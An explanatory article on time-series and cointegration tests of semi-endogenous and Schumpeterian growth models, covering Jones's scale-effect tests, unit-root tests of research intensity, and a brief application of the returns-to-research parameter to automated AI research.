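# Time-series and cointegration tests of semi-endogenous growth, and whether AI data can support them

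## The growth models under test and the statistical terms

Semi-endogenous growth theory holds that productivity keeps growing in the long run only if research input keeps growing. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995, and Samuel Kortum (1997) and Paul Segerstrom (1998) published models of the same kind. Jones (2021) explains the reasoning in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. People discover ideas, and any number of people can use the same idea at once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, which in turn depends on the total number of researchers. For income per person to keep growing, the number of researchers has to keep growing, and in the long run it cannot grow faster than the population.

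In semi-endogenous models, a government that moves more people into research raises the level of income but not its long-run growth rate. In a competing family of models, usually called Schumpeterian, devoting a constant share of resources to research is enough for steady growth, and a larger share makes growth permanently faster.

The question is whether about fifty years of data on research input and productivity can show if progress needs ever more research. Economists normally measure productivity as total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that capital and labour do not explain. They measure research input by the number of scientists and engineers doing research and development (R&D), or by real spending on it. Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, report that between 1950 and 2000 US productivity grew by an average of 1.40 percent a year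 and the number of US research workers by 4.20 percent. The extra researchers may have been necessary for the progress, or their number may simply have grown with the economy. Distinguishing between these explanations requires models that make different predictions about the data.

### The idea production function

One equation covers all the models in the dispute. In the form that Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, uses, it reads:

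growth of A = δ × (X / Q^β)^λ × A^(φ−1)

- A is productivity, and its growth is the proportional change per year.
- X is research input.
- Q is the number of product lines over which research has to spread. Nobody counts these directly, so economists substitute something that grows with the size of the economy, such as employment or GDP.
- β (beta) is the strength of that dilution. At β = 0 the number of products makes no difference; at β = 1 only research per product counts.
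- λ (lambda) is the exponent on research input. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. At λ = 0.5 it raises the growth rate by only 41 percent, because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects new discovery.
- δ (delta) is a constant that fixes the units.

The symbols vary from paper to paper. Ha and Howitt write σ for λ and use λ for the constant, while Jones's 2021 paper uses β for 1−φ.

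Most of the argument is about φ. At φ = 1, a given research effort produces the same percentage growth however advanced technology already is. At φ = 0, each doubling of A halves that growth, and at negative values it falls by more. Jones finds that aggregate US data roughly fit φ = −2 if λ is one. In that case, a doubling of A cuts the growth from a given effort to an eighth, so it takes eight times the research to keep growth constant.

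Setting φ and β gives three models. λ is positive in all of them.

| Model | φ | β | What must stay constant for growth to be steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation | 1 | 0 | The level of research input, X |
| Semi-endogenous | below 1 | 0 | The growth rate of research input |
| Schumpeterian | 1 | 1 | Research intensity, X/Q |

The first-generation models, which Paul Romer and others published around 1990, imply that a growing population makes growth accelerate, as Jones (1998) points out in *Growth*. His evidence from 1995 showed no such acceleration. The models in the other two rows address this problem in different ways. Semi-endogenous models drop the assumption that φ = 1, while Schumpeterian models keep it and add the dilution effect, in which the number of products grows in proportion to the economy, so each product gets no more research than before. In a hybrid model, with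 φ below one and β between zero and one, steady growth requires research input to keep outgrowing the dilution.

### Long-run growth in the semi-endogenous model

With β = 0 the equation becomes growth of A = δ × X^λ × A^(φ−1). Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

ln(growth of A) = ln δ + λ ln X − (1−φ) ln A

Now differentiate both sides with respect to time. The rate at which ln X changes is the growth of X, and likewise for A, so

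proportional change in the growth of A = λ × growth of X − (1−φ) × growth of A

When growth is steady the left side is zero. What remains rearranges to

growth of A = r × growth of X, where r = λ/(1−φ)

The returns to research, r, are the long-run percentage rise in productivity from a one percent rise in research input. When productivity growth exceeds r times the growth rate of X, the right-hand side is negative and growth slows; when it is below that level, growth rises. If X grows steadily, productivity growth therefore approaches r times the growth rate of X.

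If the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year and r = 0.35, productivity grows by 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 percent a year. Over fifty years, the research workforce becomes about seven times as large and productivity doubles. If workforce growth falls to 2 percent, productivity growth gradually falls towards 0.7 percent. If the workforce stops growing, productivity keeps rising, but more and more slowly. With λ = 1, its growth rate falls to 0.7 percent after 25 years and 0.35 percent after 75.

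The same parameter matters for artificial intelligence because *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) and other papers apply this model to AI research. In that setting, A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given capability. If AI systems did all of that research, better software would mean more research input. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, progress would then fade if r is below one, hold steady if r equals one and accelerate if r is above one.

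The numbers in the example are close to the American ones. Ha and Howitt's averages give r = 1.40/4.20, or about 0.33. Using researchers in the five largest advanced economies gives 0.30, and using research spending adjusted for productivity gives 0.38. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call dividing the growth rates this way the naive method and recommend it only for rough calculations. The value of r depends partly on how productivity is measured. Ha and Howitt measure it as if progress multiplied the number of workers. When labour earns two thirds of national income, this gives a growth rate about 1.5 times that of ordinary TFP.

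A more basic problem is that the naive method assumes the semi-endogenous model, so it cannot test it. Any two growing series have a ratio of growth rates, so the division would produce 0.33 even if the Schumpeterian model were true. The number would then be meaningless, because slower growth of research input would not slow productivity growth as long as research intensity did not fall.

Nor do the two models always disagree. In a full long-run equilibrium research input, the labour force and output grow together, so research intensity is constant under both theories and productivity growth is too. Herzer separates this balanced growth path from a constant growth path, on which productivity grows steadily for decades while research intensity is still rising. Semi-endogenous theory allows that, with growth made up of two parts:

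growth of A = r × growth of research intensity + r × growth of the labour force

Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, with 1.5 percent from a growing labour force and 2.5 percent from a rising share of workers in research. In the semi-endogenous model with r = 0.35, productivity grows at a steady 1.4 percent while the share rises, then growth slides towards 0.5 percent once the share stops rising. In the Schumpeterian model, growth should climb while the share rises and then stay at its new high. Jones thinks US growth has been largely transitional. He attributes only about 20 percent of growth since 1950 to population growth, and most of the rest to changes that cannot continue forever. The informative periods are therefore those in which research intensity, or the growth rate of research input, has changed a good deal.

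Schumpeterian theory also places stricter requirements on the parameters than semi-endogenous theory does. Jones showed in 1998 that the Schumpeterian result requires φ and β both to equal one. With φ = 1 and β slightly below one, population growth again makes growth accelerate. With β above one, research per product shrinks and the growth it produces dies away. Semi-endogenous theory requires only that φ be less than one. This weaker requirement can fairly count in its favour, but it also makes the theory hard to test. An economy with φ = 0.95 is semi-endogenous, yet its growth rate would take about a thousand years to close half of any gap between it and a long-run rate of 1.4 percent, and no existing data could distinguish this case from φ = 1.

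### Stationarity, unit roots and cointegration

Real data are never exactly constant, so "constant" in the table means stationary. Productivity growth is stationary if it varies from year to year but keeps returning to the same average.

A simple rule for how a series z moves from one year to the next shows the difference:

z this year = ρ × z last year + a new shock

Let z be the deviation of productivity growth from its average of 1.4 percent, and let ρ (rho) be 0.5. Suppose a shock raises growth to 3.4 percent in one year. Without further shocks, growth is 2.4, 1.9 and 1.65 percent in the next three years. The series is stationary because the shock dies out. This happens for any ρ between −1 and 1, though growth returns to its average slowly when ρ is near one.

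When ρ = 1, a shock of two points raises the series by two points permanently. The series then has a unit root, named after that coefficient of one. The simplest example is a random walk, such as a running total that rises by one each year if a coin lands heads and falls by one if it lands tails. The total is typically about 10 away from its starting point after 100 tosses and about 100 away after 10,000, and it has no level it tends to return to. Its yearly changes are stationary, because each is just a coin toss. When ρ is above one, shocks grow over time, and econometrics notes from Reed College describe such explosive series as probably uncommon in economics.

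The order of integration is the number of times one must take changes in a series to make it stationary. A stationary series is therefore I(0), while a random walk is I(1). The logarithm of productivity is I(1) if its growth rate is stationary around an average, since the growth rate is the yearly change in the logarithm. If shocks to the growth rate were permanent, so that a half-point rise from 1.4 percent left growth at 1.9 percent until the next shock, log productivity would be I(2) and one would have to take changes twice.

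A series can rise without having a unit root if it is trend-stationary, meaning that it fluctuates around a fixed line. Suppose a recession knocks productivity 3 percent below its path. A trend-stationary series returns to the old line, whereas a series with a unit root resumes its usual 1.4 percent growth from the lower level and stays 3 percent below the old path unless a favorable shock lifts it. The two kinds of series can look much the same on a graph covering a few decades.

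Two I(1) series usually drift apart, but they are cointegrated if some combination of them is stationary. Clive Granger, who shared the 2003 Nobel economics award, introduced the idea. *Statistical Methods for Economic Time Series*, the Nobel Prize's public note on that award, describes cointegration as a long-run equilibrium. The two series may deviate from it in the short run but later adjust towards it. The following invented example multiplies logarithms by 100, so one unit is about one percent.

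| Year | ln X | ln A | ln A − 0.35 × ln X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 35.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 104 | 36.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 110 | 38.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 112 | 38.9 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 118 | 41.4 | 0.1 |

Both logarithms climb unevenly, but the last column stays near zero. If it had run 0.3, 0.8, 1.1, 1.9, 2.4 and kept wandering, the two series would not be cointegrated, even if their graphs looked similar. Five years of data are too few to prove whether series are cointegrated. When two series are cointegrated, an error-correction model can express their yearly changes as a response to the previous year's gap.

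Cointegration is exactly what the growth models predict. Rearranging the logarithmic form of the semi-endogenous equation gives

ln A − r × ln X = (ln δ − ln(growth of A)) / (1−φ)

If productivity growth is stationary, the right side is stationary, so the left side must be too. Log productivity and log research input must then be cointegrated, with r as the coefficient relating them. TFP falls in some years, and a negative growth rate has no logarithm, so Ha and Howitt use a linear approximation that leads to the same condition.

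For the Schumpeterian model, the same steps imply that ln X − ln Q, the logarithm of research intensity, must be stationary. Because the coefficient is fixed at one, testing this series for a unit root is enough. The hybrid model requires a stationary combination of all three variables, ln A − r × ln X + rβ × ln Q. The extra free coefficient makes this condition easier to satisfy but the coefficients harder to estimate precisely.

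### Two kinds of misleading regression

Simply regressing productivity on research input can mislead, because ordinary regression often finds relationships between I(1) series that do not exist. Whelan (2011), in *Spurious Regressions and Cointegration*, traces this warning to Udny Yule's 1926 paper on "nonsense correlations". Granger and Newbold (1974) changed practice by demonstrating the problem in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*. They generated pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 observations long, and regressed one on the other 100 times. A standard test at the 5 percent level should give about 5 false positives in 100 regressions, but it gave 76. With five unrelated random walks as explanatory variables, it gave 96.

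The test fails because it treats each observation as independent. In a random walk, each value is the previous year's value plus a random change, so fifty observations, about as many as the annual US series provide from 1950 to 2000, hold far less information than fifty independent ones. The calculated margin of error is therefore much too small. Granger and Newbold calculated that a t-statistic, the ratio of a coefficient to its margin of error, would have to reach about 11.2 to be trustworthy, rather than the textbook threshold of about 2. A longer sample makes the problem worse, because the t-statistic between unrelated random walks grows without limit as the sample lengthens, according to teaching notes from Reed College.

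McCallum, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued, however, that researchers can remove most of the spurious regression problem in typical cases by correcting for autocorrelated residuals, meaning errors that resemble the ones before them. Granger and Newbold themselves treated such residuals as a sign of a badly specified equation. Even so, a high correlation between log productivity and log research input is almost worthless as evidence, since any two steadily rising series would show one.

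Using yearly changes largely solves the problem. In Granger and Newbold's simulations, it reduced the rate of false findings for a single explanatory variable from 76 to 8 in 100. But a regression of productivity growth on the growth of research input captures how the two move together from year to year and discards the levels. This is a serious drawback in this dispute, because the levels contain the information about the long-run relation and r. Cointegration methods are designed to keep the levels while avoiding false relationships.

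A regression is unbalanced when the dependent variable is stationary and the explanatory variable has a unit root. An example is a regression of productivity growth on the logarithm of research input, ln X. Suppose research input grows at 4 percent a year, so that ln X rises by 2 over fifty years, and each unit of ln X adds half a percentage point to productivity growth. Productivity growth would then rise by one percentage point every fifty years, which a stationary series cannot do. If productivity growth is stationary and ln X has a unit root, the long-run coefficient must therefore be zero, even if the regression estimates a different value.

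The usual significance test can't reliably show this either. *A note on spurious significance in regressions involving I(0) and I(1) variables* (2011) shows that t-statistics on unit-root variables are generally too large when the dependent variable is stationary, so effects appear significant too often. When both series are positively autocorrelated, as economic series tend to be, the excess grows with the degree of autocorrelation.

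An equation with several unit-root variables on the right can still balance, provided that they are cointegrated among themselves. This matters for the idea production function, which explains productivity growth by ln X and ln A together. If those two are cointegrated, their combination is stationary and the regression makes sense. If they are not, the same regression is unbalanced and its estimates of λ and φ are not to be trusted. One therefore has to establish the properties of the series before estimating anything, which is why the tests come in this order:

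1. Compare trends, to see whether productivity growth has risen with the level of research input and whether it has followed the growth of research input or research intensity.
2. Test each series for a unit root, including research intensity.
3. Test whether log productivity and log research input are cointegrated, with and without a measure of product variety.
4. If they are, estimate r and the speed of adjustment from an error-correction model.
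5. Fit the rival models to the earlier years and compare their forecasts for the later ones.

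## Testing whether growth rises with research input

In the first-generation models, a larger research workforce means permanently faster growth, so a steadily expanding one makes growth accelerate. Economists call this prediction a scale effect. Romer and the others who built these models assumed a constant labour force, so growth in their models did not accelerate.

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, tested the prediction in three steps:

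1. Show that the growth rate has no lasting trend.
2. Show that research input, its supposed cause, does have one.
3. Ask whether some other force could have offset the rise in research input exactly.

If research input keeps rising while growth stays flat, a model in which growth rises with research input can be correct only if something else lowered growth by a matching amount the whole time.

### American growth and American research

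Jones imagined an economist in 1929 drawing a straight line through the logarithm of US income per head from 1880 to 1929 and extending it to 1987. The line overestimates 1987 income by only about 5 percent. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year from 1880 to 1929 and 1.75 percent from 1929 to 1987. From 1950 to 1987, which excludes the Depression and the war, it averaged 1.91 percent.

Four statistical tests on annual growth from 1880 to 1987 agree with the graph.

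| Test | Result | Value needed to reach significance |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line trend in growth | +0.013 points per decade, t-statistic 0.10 | About 2 |
| Dickey-Fuller test for a unit root in growth | −7.98 | −3.51 or lower, at the 1 percent level |
| One lasting shift in mean growth, at whatever date fits best | 2.14, for a shift in 1933 | 6.17, even at the lenient 15 percent level |
| Mean of 1950–1987 minus mean of 1880–1929 | +0.10 points, t-statistic 0.11 | About 2 |

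The Dickey-Fuller result means that shocks to growth die out. Only about a quarter of one year's departure from average growth remains a year later. A series without a unit root could still follow a rising linear trend or jump once to a new level, so Jones also ran the other tests.

Research input, by contrast, has risen. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s. Real research spending followed a similar path, while TFP growth shows no distinct trend. When Jones regressed TFP growth on the number of researchers, with or without time lags, the estimated long-run response was zero or negative, depending on the specification. That regression is unbalanced, so its coefficient deserves little weight. The evidence is that research input trended upward without a matching trend in TFP growth.

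### Why the rejection survives a wide margin of error

Annual growth rates vary so much that even a century of data gives an imprecise estimate of their average. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change in mean growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from −1.69 to +1.88 percentage points. Underlying growth could therefore have roughly doubled or almost vanished without the test detecting it, so finding no significant change is, on its own, weak evidence that growth stayed constant.

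The first-generation models fail anyway because the change they predict is too large to fall within the interval. Suppose the United States had as many researchers before 1929 as it had in 1950. The models then predict growth of 1.81 percent in 1950, rising to about 9 percent by 1987 as the research workforce expanded fivefold. If the workforce expanded steadily, growth should have averaged about 4.5 percent over the period, which is 2.7 points above the earlier average and well outside the interval. Assuming equal numbers before 1929 and in 1950 favors the models, because any increase between 1929 and 1950 would make the predicted change even larger.

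This calculation uses the models in their original form, with λ = 1. If heavy duplication of effort lowers λ to 0.5, growth rises only with the square root of research input, and the same assumptions give an average of 2.8 percent for 1950–1987. That is one percentage point above the earlier mean and inside the interval. The American averages are therefore much stronger evidence against strict proportionality than against every model with φ = 1 and β = 0. The case against versions with λ below 1 has to depend more on other countries and later decades.

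### Other rich countries

Jones ran similar tests on fourteen other advanced economies for 1900–1987. The Dickey-Fuller test rejected a unit root in growth for all of them, but average growth was less stable than in the United States. It was significantly higher after 1950 than before 1930 in Australia, Austria, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. In Japan the difference was four percentage points.

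Later changes in growth are evidence against scale effects, although those jumps alone seem to support them. Between 1950 and 1988, growth declined significantly in Austria, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. Japan's growth fell by about 1.8 percentage points per decade, even though its research workforce more than tripled, from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. TFP growth also trended down in France and Japan and showed no clear trend in Germany.

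Jones suggests that postwar reconstruction explains the pattern. Every country with a jump except Australia had suffered severely in the war. Where bombing and neglect had destroyed factories and machinery, new investment had unusually high returns, and growth was high until the rebuilding was complete. The European and Japanese evidence is therefore harder to interpret than the American, because a fading recovery could hide a modest scale effect, though it could hardly hide a tripling of growth that lasted for decades.

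Growth has not picked up since Jones's data ended. *Empirical Evidence on Economic Growth* (Parker 2019) tabulates growth in income per head for 23 mostly rich countries in Europe, North America and Australasia. Growth was slower in 1996–2014 than from the 1950s to 1973 in every country except Ireland. American growth fell from 2.55 percent in the earliest period to 1.89 percent in 1974–1995 and 1.41 percent in 1996–2014. American TFP growth rose from 0.58 to 0.92 percent between the last two periods, but this was close to the 0.80 percent of the earliest period.

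### Objections to the test

The country may be the wrong unit for this test, because ideas cross borders. Japanese productivity may depend on American laboratories, so a comparison within one country could mislead. Jones replied that the number of researchers rose strongly in France, Germany, Japan and the United States, so their total rose too, and adding more countries seems unlikely to reverse that. Later figures support the reply. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, adds up the researchers in those four countries and the United Kingdom and finds that their number grew 4.8 percent a year from 1950 to 1993, an eightfold increase. Treating the rich world as a single economy therefore does not reduce the mismatch between research input and growth.

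*Something may have offset the scale effect.* Jones applied the same test to the AK models, in which a higher investment rate permanently raises growth. American investment in durable equipment rose from 4.4 percent of GDP in the early 1950s to 7.2 percent in the late 1980s. A fairly modest opposing force could have cancelled the effect of this rise on growth, although the obvious candidates, schooling and openness to trade, had also changed in ways that should raise growth. In the research-based models, the opposing force would have to be much stronger. For growth to stay flat while research staff grows fivefold, the growth that each researcher produces has to fall smoothly to a fifth of its initial level. Jones dismissed an unexplained decline of this kind as ad hoc.

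The objection is stronger than that reply suggests, because both successor theories explain why falling research productivity would offset rising research input. Each ties the fall in productivity to something that grows with the economy, either technology itself or the number of products, so the offset need not be a coincidence. *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) introduced the semi-endogenous version by modifying Romer's model. Firms still do research for profit, but φ is below one.

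*Growth may be in transition.* A defender of the first-generation models could argue that the acceleration is still to come, because an economy away from its long-run path need not grow at its long-run rate. Jones avoided this problem by testing the models' research equation, which links productivity growth to the number of researchers at every date, whether or not the economy has reached a steady state. Allowing for a delay between research and its effects does not help the models much either. If research takes twenty years to affect productivity, and research input has been growing at 4 percent a year throughout, the productivity growth rate should still rise by 4 percent of its own value each year, with a twenty-year lag.

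*The researcher counts may exaggerate the increase.* Official statistics define research narrowly, and research has become a more formal activity, so some of the measured rise may be existing work newly counted as research. The counts also include researchers in defence and space, who can barely affect measured TFP directly because statisticians value those sectors' output at cost, which by definition gives them no productivity growth. These are good reasons to distrust the exact figures. But even if the share of workers in research across the five countries grew at only half the measured rate, a case Jones considered in 2002, the number of researchers would still have more than tripled between 1950 and 1993.

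### Scale effects in emerging economies

Jones left poorer countries out because growth may work differently in countries that are still industrialising. In *New results and a model of scale effects on growth*, Luintel and Pourpourides (2026) compare 19 rich OECD countries from 1965 to 2016 with 26 emerging economies, including China, India, Brazil and Poland, from 1988 to 2016. They regress growth on the logarithms of the number of researchers and of capital spending on research, such as spending on buildings and equipment.

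Neither variable has a significant effect in the rich countries. In the emerging economies, doubling research staff is associated with income growth about 3.1 percentage points higher, and doubling research capital spending with growth about 1.1 points higher. An earlier version, *New Results and a Model of Scale Effects on Growth* (Luintel and Pourpourides, 2022), also found no scale effects in the rich countries for 1988–2016, so the different periods do not explain the contrast between the two groups.

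The emerging-economy result is fragile. Without China and India, the effect of research staff becomes insignificant (p = 0.47 for income growth and 0.60 for TFP growth), although the effect of capital spending remains. The method also has a problem. Growth is stationary but each measure of research has a unit root, so Luintel and Pourpourides use two measures and argue that the regression balances because the two are cointegrated. However, it balances only if the coefficients form the stationary combination of the two measures. For series that rise together, those coefficients must have opposite signs, as in ln A − 0.35 × ln X. Here both are positive, so the combined term keeps its unit root.

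They report that the regression's residuals are stationary, which would suggest that the problem is harmless, but a test on at most 29 years of data per country offers limited reassurance. Their estimates also allow each country its own linear trend, which absorbs steady growth in research. The coefficients therefore mostly reflect faster growth in years when a country's research was above its trend. Research may have caused that growth, but a booming economy can also afford more research. The regression includes past and future changes in research input to reduce this problem, though they may not remove it entirely.

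Even if taken at face value, the finding would not be enough to support the first-generation models, because they predict a lasting scale effect in rich countries too. A temporary scale effect is compatible with semi-endogenous theory. Luintel and Pourpourides build a model in which scale effects are large during development and fade as a country accumulates technology. They attribute the absence of scale effects in rich countries to those countries being close to their long-run equilibrium. Jones came to doubt that the United States is close to its own.

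### Constant growth with rising research intensity

The shares of people in research and of time spent in education rose a great deal while the growth rate stayed stable. In long-run equilibrium, which a stable growth rate seems to indicate, both shares would be constant. Jones reports that the fraction of American workers doing research tripled between 1950 and 1993, and that the fraction for the five large economies together more than quadrupled. The average American adult had about 8.5 years of schooling in 1950 and 12.5 in 1993.

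This is a puzzle for semi-endogenous theory as well. A one-time rise in research intensity should lift growth for some years and then let it fall back, so we would expect bumps in the growth rate. Jones's explanation is that research intensity kept rising, and each year's increase gave growth a temporary lift before the previous one had faded. A steady series of such lifts can hold growth at a constant rate above what the economy could sustain without them. Herzer also describes this constant growth path.

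Jones divides average growth in American output per hour from 1950 to 1993 into these parts:

| Source of growth | Percentage points per year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Rising research intensity in the five economies | 0.97 | 49% |
| Rising educational attainment | 0.63 | 32% |
| Growing employment in the five economies | 0.32 | 16% |
| More capital relative to output | 0.09 | 4% |
| Workers moving from production to research | −0.01 | −1% |
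| Total | 2.00 | 100% |

Each of the two research figures is a growth rate multiplied by r, the returns to research, which is 0.27. Research intensity grew by 3.6 percent a year and employment by 1.2 percent. Only the employment part could continue indefinitely, so the sustainable growth rate is about 0.3 percent a year.

The table assumes the semi-endogenous model and cannot confirm it. Jones chose r = 0.27 to make the parts add up to 2.00, so the total does not test the model. As a partial check, he did a separate calculation with values of r from 0.05 to 0.33, a range he based on statistical estimates, and the sustainable part again came to no more than 20 percent of growth. The exercise shows that semi-endogenous theory can accommodate flat growth together with rising research intensity, and what that would imply.

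A constant growth path also needs some luck, because research intensity and education must rise at roughly steady rates for decades. This is a milder requirement than the "miraculous" offset that Jones complained in 1995 defenders of the older models relied on, since the data on schooling and on the five economies' research do show fairly smooth increases. Research intensity cannot rise forever, because no more than the whole labour force can do research, but that limit is distant. Less than 1 percent of workers in the five economies were researchers in 1993, and at 3.6 percent growth a year the share would take roughly 130 years to reach 100 percent.

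When research intensity stops rising, growth should decline slowly. With r = 0.20 and λ = 0.5, Jones calculates that productivity growth would take about 26 years to halve. If research intensity had stopped rising in 1950, productivity fifty years later would have been 17 to 32 percent below trend, depending on λ. He is cautious about forecasting such a slowdown because an earlier source of growth was replaced when it ended. Much of American growth in the nineteenth century came from a rising ratio of capital to output, which could not rise forever, and when it stopped, education and research replaced it as sources of growth.

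### What flat growth leaves undecided

Comparing trends rules out the models in which growth is proportional to research input, but it does not measure φ. If β is zero, flat growth alongside steadily growing research input determines only the ratio λ/(1−φ), which is about one third in American data. Many pairs of values give that ratio, such as λ = 1 with φ = −2, or λ = 0.5 with φ = −0.5. If β is one, φ can equal one.

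Data covering a longer period have the same limitation. Jones's 1998 paper cites Michael Kremer's work on the period from one million BC to the twentieth century, when larger populations went with faster growth, as a scale effect implies. Kremer showed that a semi-endogenous model fits that evidence too. Jones concluded that only estimates of φ and β could settle which class of models best describes long-run growth.

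One could test Schumpeterian theory by repeating the three steps with research intensity as the proposed cause of growth. Measured by the number of researchers, intensity rose but growth did not, which is evidence against the theory. Its defenders can reply that research spending relative to GDP is a better measure. Even the American researcher share did not rise smoothly. It bulged between 1955 and 1975 with the space programme and the defence build-up, and we cannot tell from a few decades of data with a hump in the middle whether the share has a lasting trend.

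## Testing each series for a unit root

Schumpeterian theory requires research intensity to be stationary whenever productivity growth is stationary. Unit-root tests on American data have produced conflicting results on whether research intensity is stationary. Ha and Howitt rejected a unit root in all seven of their measures of research intensity for 1950–2000. Herzer could not reject a unit root in the share of researchers in employment for 1981–2014, and he suspects that the earlier rejections came from too few lags in the test.

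### The augmented Dickey-Fuller test

Both papers use the augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) test. Subtracting last year's value from both sides of the rule z this year = ρ × z last year + a new shock gives an equation for the yearly change, to which the test adds a few terms:

change in z = a + b × t + (ρ − 1) × z last year + c₁ × last year's change + … + cₖ × the change k years ago + shock

- z is the series under test, usually in logarithms.
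- a is the intercept, which lets the series have an average other than zero.
- b × t is an optional straight-line trend, where t counts the years.
- ρ − 1 measures the pull back towards the average or trend. If ρ = 0.8, it is −0.2, and a fifth of any gap closes each year.
- c₁ to cₖ describe short-run momentum or reversal, and k is the number of lags.

The null hypothesis is that ρ = 1, so there is no pull and the series has a unit root. The test statistic is the estimate of ρ − 1 divided by its standard error, and the test rejects the null if this statistic is sufficiently negative.

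With fifty observations, rejecting a unit root at the 5 percent level requires a t-statistic below about −2.92 if the regression has an intercept, or about −3.50 if it has an intercept and a trend. In an ordinary regression, the threshold would be −1.68. The unit-root thresholds are stricter because any finite stretch of a random walk crosses its own average, which makes it look as if it were returning there. With fifty observations of a random walk, the regression with an intercept gives an average estimate of ρ of about 0.9, even though the true value is 1. David Dickey and Wayne Fuller worked out the thresholds by simulation in the 1970s.

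Ha and Howitt obtain a test statistic of −1.03 for log productivity, which does not reject a unit root. They obtain −7.00 for its yearly change, which rejects one, so they treat log productivity as I(1). Herzer obtains −0.93 and −6.28 for the later period, which lead to the same classification.

Neither paper includes a trend in these tests, which weakens the result for the level of productivity. A test with only an intercept rarely rejects a unit root in a trend-stationary series that keeps rising. The papers show that productivity growth is stationary, but they do not rule out that log productivity is trend-stationary.

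Leaving out the trend is the right choice for research intensity. If a test with a trend rejected a unit root, intensity could still be fluctuating around a rising trend, and a rising trend would contradict the theory as much as a unit root would.

### Seven measures of American research intensity

Ha and Howitt divide the number of researchers or research spending by some measure of the size of the economy. They also repeat five of the tests excluding defence and space research. The 5 percent critical value is about −2.92 in all the tests.

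| Measure of research intensity | ADF statistic | Yearly trend, as % of average | ADF statistic without defence and space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in five economies / US employment | −3.59 | +1.98 | — |
| US researchers / employment | −3.06 | +1.32 | −0.90 |
| Researchers in five economies / US employment adjusted for schooling | −3.90 | +1.46 | — |
| US researchers / employment adjusted for schooling | −3.46 | +0.77 | −0.76 |
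| Productivity-adjusted spending / employment | −3.83 | +0.78 | −3.15 |
| Productivity-adjusted spending / employment adjusted for schooling | −3.62 | +0.22 | −3.29 |
| Research spending / GDP | −3.78 | +0.40 | −3.14 |

Every statistic in the second column rejects a unit root. The first five measures, but not the last two, also have statistically significant upward trends. A series with a lasting upward trend has no constant average to return to, so the two columns seem to conflict.

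The shape of the series probably explains this. Suppose a ratio starts at 1.4 percent and each year closes a tenth of the gap to 2.6 percent. It always rises, but fastest when it is lowest, and an ADF regression with only an intercept treats that pattern as reversion to a mean. Ha and Howitt give this explanation for the ratio of civilian research spending to GDP, which keeps rising, but more and more slowly.

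The same pattern affects series that are clearly not stationary. The number of researchers in the five economies grew about tenfold between 1950 and 2000, but its growth was slowing, so the ADF test on its logarithm gives a statistic of −2.62 and rejects a unit root at the 10 percent level. A rejection in this kind of test is therefore weak evidence that research intensity has a stable average.

When defence and space are excluded (last column), the tests come nowhere near rejecting a unit root in the researcher shares, but they still reject one in the spending measures. Ha and Howitt prefer to keep defence and space in the data because military research contributed so much to computing and aeronautics. That is reasonable, but it means the result for researchers depends on the military and space build-up of the 1950s and 1960s. Their civilian researcher count is also only an estimate, calculated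 by multiplying the total number of researchers by the civilian share of spending.

### How too few lags produce false rejections

The ADF test is valid only if the lagged changes capture all the short-run patterns in the series. Otherwise the remaining patterns distort the estimate of ρ.

Suppose the true research share is 2.5 percent, but a survey error raises one year's figure to 2.7 before it returns to 2.5 the next year. This looks like a shock of 0.2 percentage points that disappears within a year, as it would in a stationary series, even if real changes in the share are permanent. Including enough lagged changes in the regression accounts for most of this reversal, but with too few, the estimate of ρ is too low and the test rejects a true unit root too often.

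Slower reversals cause the same problem. A government may expand a research programme and cut it four years later. A regression with one lag cannot link the cut to the expansion, so it attributes the cut to the high level of research at the time, which lowers the estimate of ρ.

There are several rules for choosing the number of lags. The Schwarz criterion, which Ha and Howitt used, weighs fit against a heavy penalty for each extra lag, so it tends to select few. The general-to-specific method starts with a maximum number and drops the longest lag until the longest remaining one is significant.

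Herzer compared two methods of choosing the lag length, using Jones's data on the share of American workers in research, which roughly tripled from 1950 to 1993. The Schwarz criterion selected one lag, and the test indicated that the share was stationary. The general-to-specific method selected four, and the test no longer rejected a unit root. Ha and Howitt had reported almost identical results with a modified version of the Schwarz criterion, but this is a weak check because the modified version also selects one lag in Jones's data.

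This makes the rejections for researcher shares doubtful, but it doesn't prove that those shares have a unit root. Each extra lag removes an observation and adds a coefficient, so a test with four lags on 44 years of data can easily fail to reject a unit root even when the series is stationary. Herzer also reports no such comparison for research spending relative to GDP, the measure that best fits Schumpeterian theory.

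The researcher counts are also incomplete. According to Herzer, the historical American survey series that begins in 1954 has no figures for eleven years between 1955 and 1982. Economists usually fill such gaps by assuming constant growth between the known years, which makes the yearly changes in logarithms identical throughout each gap. The filled series therefore contains less information than its length suggests, and its short-run patterns are partly artificial.

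### Newer tests and a test of stationarity

Econometricians later developed two families of tests to improve on the ADF test. Graham Elliott, Thomas Rothenberg and James Stock published the DF-GLS test in 1996. It estimates the average or trend of a series assuming that ρ is slightly below one (0.86 for fifty observations and no trend), subtracts that estimate, and runs the Dickey-Fuller regression on what remains. This makes it better at detecting slow returns to the average, but it loses that advantage when a series starts far from its average, as American research intensity did in the 1950s. Serena Ng and Pierre Perron (2001) applied the same adjustment to four other statistics, which falsely reject a unit root less often when changes in the series tend to reverse. They also proposed a lag-selection rule that chooses more lags when such reversals are strong.

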